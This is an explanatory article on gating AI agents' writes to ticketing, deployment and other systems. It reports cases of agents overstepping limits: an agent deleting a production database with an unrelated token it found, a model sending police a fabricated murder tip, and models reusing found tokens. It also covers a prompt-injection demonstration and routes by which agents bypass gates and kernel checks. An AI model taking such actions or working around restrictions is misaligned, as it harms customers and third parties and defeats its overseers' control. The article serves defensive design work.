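# Mediating AI agents' write access to ticketing, deployment and other external systems

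## What does it mean to mediate an AI agent's writes?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by operating other software. Companies now let agents open tickets, edit customer records, merge code and release new versions of their products. The agent does this by sending requests to the other system's API (application programming interface), the set of commands that the system accepts from other programs. A mediation layer is software between the agent and the external system that decides whether each request goes through. It matters most for writes, which are requests that create, change or delete something in the external system, whereas reads only fetch information.

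An operations agent at a company with an online shop might read an incident report about failing payments, file a ticket in the payments team's queue, and request deployment of a corrected version of the checkout service to production. The first action is a read and the other two are writes. If the agent has direct access, it holds a credential for each API and calls the API with no separate check in between. The ticketing and deployment systems will then carry out any request that the agent's credentials cover, even one that makes no sense.

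### One tool call, from model to API and back

A language model produces text and cannot touch a ticketing system. The software that runs the model in a loop and acts on its output is the harness. It starts by sending the model the task, the incident report and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request with an operation name and arguments. For the ticket it might look like this:

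```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_ticket",
            "arguments": {"project": "PAYMENTS",
                          "title": "Checkout errors since 09:40",
                          "priority": "high"}}}
```

No ticket exists at this point. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) builds a harness around the same separation, treating the model's output as a proposal and leaving the host program to authorise execution.

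Next the harness looks up `create_ticket` and runs the code behind that name. The code sends a request to the ticketing system with an API credential, a secret key or token that the system uses to identify the caller and look up its permissions. The ticketing system creates the record and returns its number. The harness adds that result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

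The JSON above follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). The code that performs the operation runs in a separate program, an MCP server, and the harness communicates with it through a client. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it leaves the method to the server's developer. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs.

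A mediation layer fills that gap. It can sit in the harness, in the MCP server, or in a separate process between the two or just before the API. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has checks in the harness that first run the customer's own check scripts and then apply the customer's deny and ask rules. According to Anthropic, those rules apply even if a script has approved the call.

Mediation layers come in two main forms, wrappers and proxies. A wrapper replaces the full API with a few purpose-built operations. For example, the operations agent might get `file_payments_incident`, which takes a title and a priority but no `project` argument, because the queue is fixed in the code. A proxy, or gateway, keeps the API's original calls and checks them before forwarding them. The agent still sends `create_ticket` with a project name, and the proxy compares that name with a list. A proxy can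 check only the parts of a call that it reads. Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without reading the body. However, a gateway that reads only the tool's name can detect that the agent is creating a ticket but not which queue the ticket is for, because arguments appear only in the body unless the server's developer marks them for copying into headers.

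### Why writes need different treatment

If an agent misreads an incident report, the immediate damage is a wrong idea in a conversation that its operator can discard. If it files a ticket in the wrong queue, the ticket remains after the conversation ends, and an engineer who never saw the agent's reasoning, or a script, can act on it as if a colleague had filed it. A mistaken deployment reaches customers. Some writes can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Sending `create_ticket` twice can also create two tickets, whereas fetching the report again only returns the same text.

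As early as 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed unauthorised modification separately from unauthorised release in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and observed that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. Restricting what an agent can read therefore does not by itself limit what it can break.

In MCP, a tool's developer can label it as read-only, as destructive, or as safe to call again with the same arguments. Clients should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. But the labels are only hints, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It advises developers to use deterministic controls for real guarantees.

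Reads still matter here because they can lead to unwanted writes. In a prompt injection, text the agent reads steers it into actions its user did not ask for. Suppose customers can comment on the incident report, and one comment contains an instruction to deploy an old version with a known security hole. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's from an attacker's. Reading the comment changes nothing in the company's systems. If the agent then requests the deployment, a mediation layer can still block the request before any harm is done.

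### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every task. It might tell the model to file tickets only in the payments queue and never to deploy a change that nobody has approved. The model receives this only as text, so the sentence makes a compliant tool call more likely but cannot block a noncompliant one. A gate enforces a rule in code, with a deterministic check on a single proposed write before it runs. For the queue rule, the gate compares the call's `project` argument with the permitted value and returns an error if they differ, so the ticket does not appear in the wrong queue, whatever the model outputs.

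Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where prompt instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness permits. A good prompt leads to fewer refused calls. When a gate does refuse a call, the harness can pass the error back to the model, which often corrects the request.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. The leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo sorts enforcement mechanisms from soft, which rely on a machine-learning model and guarantee nothing, to hard, which are deterministic. Some policies, such as a ban on flattering the user, are too vague for hard enforcement, but rules about access to a production database are precise enough for it.

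Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often rules given in the prompt fail. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. They ran an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters and counted the state-changing calls that broke the policy.

| Tasks | Policy only in the prompt | Policy also in a gate |
|---|---|---|
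| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The airline figure assumes that every change needs its own confirmation from the customer, which is a strict reading of one clause. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate without a gate falls to 36.8%, still more than one call in three. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse on the airline tasks, with 86.9% of its calls breaking the policy without the gate and 7.1% with it. Neither model is close to the best of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a frontier agent would break policy. Microsoft's figure has a different weakness, since the company published it while introducing its own enforcement toolkit. It comes from an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which agents under prompt-only rules violated policy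 at a rate of 26.67%.

Prompted rules and gates still give different kinds of protection when the model is stronger. A stronger model breaks a prompted rule less often, while a gate that runs on every call stops all the cases its rule describes, but no others. In a separate benchmark of attacks, Yu and colleagues traced one harmful calendar entry to a gate that had correctly enforced its compiled rule, but the rule was weaker than the policy clause behind it.

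### The reference monitor

Moving a rule from the prompt into code is not enough if the agent can go around the code or rewrite it. The conditions for a check that holds are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to run any program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

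- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

An agent can bypass a gate without being malicious, because it has legitimate access and can compose calls that no programmer wrote in advance. If the operations agent also has a command line and a copy of the ticketing credential, it can send the same request without going through the gate on `create_ticket`. If the gate runs on a machine where the agent can edit files, the agent may be able to switch it off. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, concede this about their own product, a gate that runs as a local process beside the agent. The gate signs its records so that an operator can detect later edits to the history, but an agent with shell access can still disable it for future writes.

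Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each program to its own memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A company could recreate this flaw with a gateway that checks the agent's calls but allows every call from a build server that the agent can trigger.

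Saltzer and Schroeder turned such lessons into design principles. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also requires caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because a deployment approval from this morning may no longer hold. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. They justified it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents, and this reasoning suits agents well. An agent whose credential can only create tickets in one queue cannot delete a project, even if it reads malicious instructions or reasons badly.

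The same paper describes a forerunner of the wrapper called a "protected subsystem", a set of programs with sole access to some data. Other programs can reach that data only through specified entry points, so the subsystem's designer can impose any rule a program can express, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes. Anderson had written that a similar design, a secure query system, works if users have only the system's own facilities and cannot use them for general programming.

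### The questions to settle about each write

Microsoft summarizes mediation as deciding whether a given agent may call a given tool, with given arguments, at a given time. For writes, it helps to split that decision into six questions, because answering each one requires different information.

| Question | The ticket | The deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Which agent, working for which engineer | Whether that engineer may release to production |
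| What operation? | Creating a ticket, as opposed to closing or deleting one | Releasing a version, as opposed to changing the release process |
| Which destination? | The payments team's queue | The checkout service, in production |
| Which current state? | Whether the incident is still open | Whether this exact version has passed its tests and has approval |
| How often? | Whether a ticket for this incident already exists | Whether an earlier request is still running |
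| Can it be undone? | Someone can close it, after the team has had the alert | The old version can return, but lost data may not |

Identity comes first in the table because the other answers often depend on it. Anderson's scheme assumed that every user was positively identified at all times. If ten agents share one token, the deployment system cannot determine from the token which agent sent a request or on whose behalf.

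A routing check tests where a write is going. It can be a simple comparison, because the destination is usually visible in the call itself. State validation tests whether a write is permitted given the current contents of the record it would change, so the layer often has to look something up. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes how, without this lookup, an action can be correct in form, approved by the user and apparently sensible, yet still break the organisation's policy because the deciding fact never appeared in anything the agent saw. For example, the payments team may have frozen releases an hour ago in a calendar the agent had no reason to open, and better instructions in the prompt would not make up for that missing fact.

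The last question affects how much freedom an agent can earn. A mediation layer can allow a call, reject it, or turn it into a staged write, which it records as a request and carries out later, after checks or a person's approval. Taneja and Weber sort agent actions into 33 classes, and in their system 20 of these can move from human approval to running unattended after enough clean approvals. The other 13, including deployments, can never run unattended, on the ground that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". This rule is strict for a team that can restore yesterday's version in a minute, though restoring it would not by itself recover customers' orders that the faulty version had overwritten.

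## What goes wrong when an agent can call the API directly?

When an agent has direct access, only the external system can reject a write, and many APIs reject a request only if its credential is invalid or lacks permission. In April 2026, a small software company lost its production database to a request whose credential was valid and had the required permission.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April a coding agent was working for PocketOS in the staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. The agent came from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder told the story on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production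 Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it went like this:

1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage where Railway keeps a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.
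4. From the command line, it sent Railway's API a deletion request with the token attached.
5. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database. The whole thing took nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The core of the request fits on one line:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
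```

Railway's API uses GraphQL, where a write is called a "mutation". The only argument in this line is an opaque identifier, so neither an agent nor a person can tell from it whether the write will affect staging or production. A routing check would have to look up the volume first.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. That fits the request, but it is weak evidence of what produced the call, because a model asked to explain itself composes a plausible account from the conversation so far. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. The deletion was a call to Railway's API, not a command to git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Most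 people would see that the rule's purpose extends to databases, but a gate that enforced its exact wording would have allowed the deletion.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

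Railway's chief executive had replied to Crane's first public posts that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by Monday 27 April, when Crane posted the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that the original post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of that week.

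### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway agree on the command and on where the token came from. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each one carries unlimited power, and that Railway did not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway's answer came in a post on its company blog by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, who listed four kinds of access:

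| Kind of access | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever permissions a user has explicitly granted to a third-party app |

PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave the customer more access than the work required.

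Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources, since a project token tied to staging could not have touched a production volume. Crane seems to have been right about operations. The first three kinds of token in the list limit where a token works, but nothing in their descriptions limits what it can do there. A token for managing web domains presumably has to reach production, because customers visit those domains there, so even the narrowest project token for that job would have covered the environment containing the database. OAuth permissions are more granular, but Railway designed them for outside apps acting on a user's behalf, and a developer who wants a token for a quick script is unlikely to use them.

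### A delay in the dashboard and none in the API

If a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab, automated deployment scripts had always relied on the API to run any mutation an authenticated caller requested. The designers had put the safeguard in the dashboard, where they expected people to make mistakes, so an agent that calls the API from a command line bypasses it.

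Railway's staff knew that the API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer with two volumes attached at the same path tried to fix the conflict with `volumeDelete` and removed the one with the production data. The customer asked for help in a Railway forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The employee pointed to a warning in the API's documentation and offered no way to get the data back. The customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and mentioned no agent, so the missing delay was dangerous to people as well.

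After the PocketOS case, Railway changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours and let the customer undo it. It also delayed the deletion of backups. The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane quoted a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. Crane evidently did not know that Saturday that such a copy might exist, and for more than a day Railway could not confirm that it would help.

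Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, for all destructive operations. One suggestion was to make the caller type the volume's name, but an agent can look up the name and type it. Approval by text message would stop an agent, but it would also halt every script that deletes old volumes overnight. A delay lets those scripts run as before and still leaves time to notice a mistake.

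Railway now prefers agents to use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claimed that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The PocketOS agent is a partial counterexample, because it used a general-purpose command for sending web requests rather than a Railway tool. The MCP server protects a company only if its agents can no longer call the API directly.

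### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case involved no credential. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, visited randomly selected web pages, made up example tasks for each and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia Police Department form. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named the street given on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty.

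Anthropic's instructions for the test barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal details, or sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic put it in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). On a literal reading, the model broke none of these rules unless a false murder tip counts as destructive, and instructions like these leave that judgement to the model.

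Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks the model that sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but it makes little difference to the police, who objected to fabricated information arriving "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

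The tip went to the department's spam and never reached an investigator. Officials did not explain why it went there, so this may have been luck. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, though the police give the date as 7 October.

A list of permitted writes, enforced in code, would have changed the outcome. For a test like this one it could be very short:

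```text
allow    read any public page
allow    submit forms on practice.example
refuse   everything else
```

The tip form falls under the last line, which refuses by default, so the list protects the police department even though nobody writing it had to think of police forms. Anthropic's instructions named some forbidden actions and did not restrict anything else. Moving those instructions into a gate would not have helped, because even a gate that enforced them perfectly could have let the tip through.

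A gate between the browser and the internet could enforce most of this by checking the type of each web request. Browsers fetch pages with GET requests and send most forms that change something with POST requests, so the gate can refuse a POST to any site that isn't on the list. Some sites, though, change data in response to a GET, and others use POST for an ordinary search, which the gate would block needlessly. The list also makes the test less realistic, since the model could fill in a form on an unlisted site but never send it. But the gate would log each refused request on the night it happened, so Anthropic could have learned in July that its model was sending tips to the police.

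Anthropic shut down the test process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic built new tooling that blocked every disclosed case when the company tried it on them. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the tooling. It doesn't show how the tooling would handle a form or a workaround that no one has reported yet.

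### A ticket that ended in a dropped table

Neither the PocketOS case nor the Philadelphia police case involved an attacker. Eve Security, a security vendor, staged a demonstration of the further harm an attacker could cause. It asked an AI agent to close a ticket in Linear, which software teams use to track their work, and the agent deleted a whole table from a production database. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, which carries the vendor's post, attributes the deletion to prompt injection.

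Such an attack requires the agent to read text that an outsider can influence and to hold a database connection with permission to drop tables. Closing a ticket doesn't require that connection. If the agent's only write were a `close_ticket` operation, malicious text could at worst make it close the wrong ticket. A database account that can add rows but not drop tables would also have saved the table, though an attacker could still use it to insert false records.

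The demonstration is evidence that an agent can be led from a ticket to a database. The vendor chose the conditions and benefits from an alarming result, so the demonstration doesn't indicate how often this happens to real companies.

### Why the number of incidents is unknown

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, including Agent Guardian, so it has an interest in a high number. The total means little without a definition of damage and a way to exclude duplicates and rumours. Even a carefully checked total would not give a rate of damage, because nobody knows how many agents were running over the same period or how many writes they made without trouble.

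Incidents get into public databases because somebody publicises them. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page links the PocketOS deletion, as incident 1469, to three reports. Crane had publicised that deletion to an audience of millions, while the customer who lost a volume on 13 April wrote a short forum post. The Philadelphia tip would have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not gone back through its own records, and a company with less monitoring might never have noticed it. Counts of known incidents therefore leave out an unknown number of unpublicised ones, so the well-known cases are more useful for working out causes than for estimating risk.

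### Separating the causes

Four causes recur in these cases, in different combinations.

| Cause | PocketOS | Police tip | Linear demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential with too much scope | Yes, an account-wide token for a job about web domains | No, the form was public | Yes, permission to drop a table for a job about a ticket |
| Wrong guess by the agent | Yes, that the deletion would stay in staging | Yes, that a real tip form was suitable for an example task | The agent acted on the injected text |
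| Hostile text | No | No | Yes |
| No protection at the destination | Yes, immediate deletion | In part: the form took an anonymous tip, which then went to spam | The database carried out the command |

The PocketOS deletion needed three of these causes at once. A token that could only manage domains would have failed on `volumeDelete`. A 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion that same afternoon. If the agent had stopped to ask about the credential mismatch, it would never have sent the request. Any one of these would have prevented or reversed the deletion, so the public argument over whether Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS was to blame has no single answer. A company that runs agents will find it more useful to know which causes it can remove by itself.

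Credential scope is usually the easiest of these to control, if the other system offers narrow credentials. But least privilege has to cover every credential the agent can find, including those nobody meant it to have. The PocketOS token was in an unrelated file. According to Bot Mutiny, in one of the other cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. In another, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the agency's fee. An inventory of what an agent may use therefore has to start from what it can read, and the surest remedy is to keep secrets where it cannot read them.

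The agent's own guesses are harder to fix. Crane stressed that PocketOS was paying for what was then Anthropic's flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. Newer models are more capable, but Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed in October to what it calls persistence, in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The PocketOS agent did much the same when it hit a credential problem and looked for another token. This may get worse in one respect as models improve, since a more capable agent finds more ways around an obstacle. Limits enforced in code can also have bugs. According to Crane, in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to limit the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. An agent had deleted files and terminated running processes after its user typed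 "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

An agent's honest mistakes are usually ordinary, and a rare catastrophic one may not occur in a year of work. But an attacker who uses hostile text to steer the agent will look for the most damaging write its credentials allow, and can try again with different wording if the first attempt fails. A record of a thousand clean ticket closures is therefore some evidence about the risk of accidents, but almost none about the risk of attack.

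Only the provider can add protection to its own API, as Railway did, and the change covers people and scripts as well as agents. If a provider hasn't done so, its customers can add a delay in a mediation layer, which could turn each `volumeDelete` into a staged write and hold it for two days. On 24 April, however, such a layer would have saved the database only if the agent had been unable to reach another working token.

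## Where must the checks sit, and who should hold the credentials?

A mediation layer can check only the writes that pass through it. Any check that covered only the agent's Railway tools would have missed the PocketOS deletion. A company therefore has to put its checks on the routes the agent's writes take, and make sure no usable credentials are available on any other route.

### Four positions for a check

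The online shop's operations agent could create a ticket in at least three ways. It could make a tool call that the harness sends over the network to a remote tool server, call a tool server on its own machine, or run a script that contacts the ticketing API directly. These routes use different software, and a check covers only the routes that pass through it.

A network gateway between the harness and the remote tool servers receives each request in full, including its arguments. But a harness can also start a tool server as a local program, and their messages bypass the gateway because they travel through pipes rather than over the network. A script that opens its own connection also bypasses the gateway, unless the company blocks all other outbound traffic.

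The harness's own permission system acts earlier, just before the harness carries out a tool call. It covers both local and remote tools, and it can use the tool's name, the arguments and the session to decide. But it decides only once, before the call runs. If the call runs a script, the harness can allow or refuse the script, but it doesn't follow what the script does next. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, which a rule about commits would miss if it checked only tool calls.

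A policy engine inside the agent process checks argument values against declarative rules when the agent's program calls a tool. This suits rules such as a maximum refund or a fixed list of queues. Like the harness's permissions, the engine can't check what scripts do. It also shares a process with the code it restrains, so a bug or a tampered library could disable it, which makes Anderson's requirement of a tamper-proof mechanism hard to meet.

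Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to points in the kernel, known as hooks, to record or stop these operations. A script's connection to the ticketing system is visible at these hooks, whichever tool call started the script.

However, the kernel might record only that process 4121 opened a connection to a certain address. Most programs encrypt a request before they hand it to the kernel, so the ticket's queue is unreadable there. The record also doesn't identify the tool call or the session, and it includes operations from unrelated programs on the same machine. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for their coding agents, and judged that kernel hooks could enforce about 45% of them. Another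 38% required inspecting file contents, and the rest concerned things like reasoning and style.

### Fifteen ways for an action to take effect

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, put numbers on these differences. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect and eight deployment designs, from no control at all to enforcement in the kernel. For each pair they worked out what should happen. An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where a policy applies, "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter, and "bypassed" if it meets neither. Some outcomes depend on how a company connects the parts. Counting up their matrix gives this:

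| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, other outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, other outbound traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions plus a plain gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
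| Policy engine in the agent process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway checks only tool calls sent over HTTP to a remote server. Harness permissions also check two kinds of call to local tool servers, tools that run inside the harness, and the launch of other programs. The only path that kernel checks miss entirely is a tool whose effects all stay in the agent program's memory, which therefore writes nothing to an external system.

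Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- operations that a tool's own code performs directly on files or network sockets
- requests that go through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler or another background service
- processes that keep running after the call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

In most of these cases, the harness makes its decision when a tool call begins, and the effect comes later or from a different program. Yet most existing products sit where coverage is narrow. Gateways were the largest group in Toyoda and colleagues' survey of deployed systems, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy tool they could test.

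They then built all eight designs on cloud servers. For each design, a runner replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model. A separate eBPF sensor recorded what the kernel carried out, and the study treated that record as the truth and checked each product's own log against it. Before a run could start, the control had to refuse one forbidden action to show that it was working. A refusal during the run counted only if the sensor confirmed that the action had left no trace.

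Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct network connections or accessed credentials. With both harness permissions and a gateway in place, a policy evaluated only the seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect without evaluation. Using a gateway and blocking other outbound traffic stopped the two direct network connections.

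ActPlane did almost the reverse. It checked only 7 of the 15 actions, although a tool in the kernel should be able to check nearly all of them. It allowed six and killed one, a new process. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls and one network message. A product checks only the operations it has hooks for, and ActPlane had none that caught the tool calls. The network message got through because of a gap that ActPlane's developers had documented. Installing the tool was not trivial either, since its programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. Speed is not the obstacle, because Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane adds 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads.

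On these figures, harness permissions and ActPlane would together have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran them together. Toyoda and colleagues recommend that kind of pairing. They think combinations below the kernel add detail to inspect but no coverage. That's true of the pair they tested, harness permissions with a plain gateway, but it looks too strong as a general rule. Their matrix shows that harness permissions miss direct network connections, while a gateway with blocked outbound traffic prevents them, so a company is better covered with both than with either alone.

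The 15 measured actions exercised only four of the matrix's 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls, direct operations by a tool's code and direct network connections. The other rows are based on reasoning from the designs. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may be incomplete. Because the actions were replayed, the measurements don't show how often a working agent takes each path. They also don't assess whether the checks reached the right decision, so a gateway whose only rule is to permit every ticket would score as well as one with careful rules.

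### Keeping the write credential out of the agent's reach

For writes to external systems, a company doesn't have to watch every path. A background process or a scheduled job can create a ticket only if it can reach the ticketing API and present a credential that the API accepts. If the mediation layer holds the only such credential and the network lets the agent reach only the layer, most of the bypassed paths lead nowhere. For the operations agent, a ticket would then go like this:

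1. The agent's process starts with a token that works only at the gateway and expires after a few minutes. It has no ticketing credential.
2. The model calls `create_ticket`, and the harness sends the call to the gateway with that token.
3. The gateway verifies the token and applies its rules for this agent, this operation and this queue.
4. If the rules permit the ticket, the gateway takes the ticketing credential from its own store and sends a new request to the ticketing API.
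5. The gateway returns the ticket's number. The credential never enters the model's conversation or any file that the agent can read.

AWS sells a gateway that works this way. According to *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, it verifies the caller's token on inbound requests and uses separately stored credentials for outbound requests, with exactly one authentication set-up for each target system. GitHub's agentic workflows go further by running the agent in one job and performing the writes in another.

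The network rule matters because nobody can be sure they have found every stray credential. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more. With the network closed, an agent that finds one can't reach a system that would accept it.

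In practice, the network can't be closed completely, because the harness has to reach the model's provider and a coding agent usually needs to download software packages. Each extra destination needs to be reviewed, since the agent could write to any site that accepts uploads. The network restrictions also have to cover anything the agent can start. A job handed to a scheduler outside the agent's container may run with the host machine's network access, and perhaps with its credentials.

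Developers' laptops are the hardest case because an agent running there under the developer's account has all of the developer's access, including saved logins. NIST's post recommends a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container for such agents, which also gives the company a boundary where it can filter traffic.

Some agents need their own credential, for instance because the system they write to has no gateway yet. That credential should be narrow in scope and short-lived. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which an API accepts from anyone who has a copy. The DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) standard ties a token to a secret key and requires the caller to prove with each request that it holds the key. This makes a token copied from a log useless without the key, but it doesn't limit what an agent that legitimately holds both can do.

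A gateway that holds the credentials for tickets, customer records and deployments is a more valuable target than any single agent, and a flaw in it exposes all three systems. A company can reduce that risk by running separate gateways, or at least by keeping the deployment credential apart from the rest.

### Whose authority does a write carry?

Once the gateway holds the ticketing credential, the ticketing system receives every request under the gateway's name. That credential has to be broad enough for all the agents and people behind the gateway, so the gateway can become a confused deputy, a privileged service that someone with less authority uses to do something they could not do themselves.

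On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US released the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026; Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. In a second scenario, an attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

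A gateway avoids this only if it knows which agent is calling and for whom. That takes several steps.

The agent first needs its own identity. The agencies recommend that companies give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keep a registry of agents, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs verifiable identities, can issue these credentials. The gateway can then tell the operations agent from the nine others that used to share its token.

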